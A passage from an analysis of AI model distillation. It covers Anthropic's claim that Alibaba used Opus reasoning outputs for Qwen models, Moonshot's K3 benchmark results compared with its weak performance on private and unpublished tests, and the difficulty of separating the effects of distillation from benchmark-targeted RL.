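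The release dates also make it hard to match exchanges to models. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used reasoning from Opus 4.6 and 4.7 to improve Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. But Alibaba released its first Qwen 3.5 model on February 16, only 11 days after Opus 4.6 and two months before Opus 4.7. Anthropic may mean later versions of Qwen 3.5, or Alibaba may have used the data in experiments it never released.

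### New and private tests

K3's results fit Epoch's warning that distilled models may be tuned to particular benchmarks. Moonshot published results for K3 on 35 benchmarks, and it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Twenty-four of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or agentic tasks. None tested long documents or cybersecurity, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics benchmark in the set. K3 then did poorly on FrontierMath, most of whose problems are unpublished.

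The large Qwen 3.5 model scored well on public benchmarks but very badly on the ten security scenarios in Lebovic's private test. Qwen 3.6 Plus, which Alibaba released six weeks later, did well on the same scenarios. Models that learn from others are therefore not permanently weak on unfamiliar tests.

Causes other than distillation are also possible. RL on tasks resembling popular benchmarks also produces a model that does better on those benchmarks than on others. K3's weakness in hard mathematics could come from a shortage of difficult problems for RL or from a weaker base model. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to find distilled and undistilled models with equal scores on public benchmarks and compare them on the same private tests. That comparison is almost impossible for outsiders to make with models near the frontier, because developers keep their training data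 secret.
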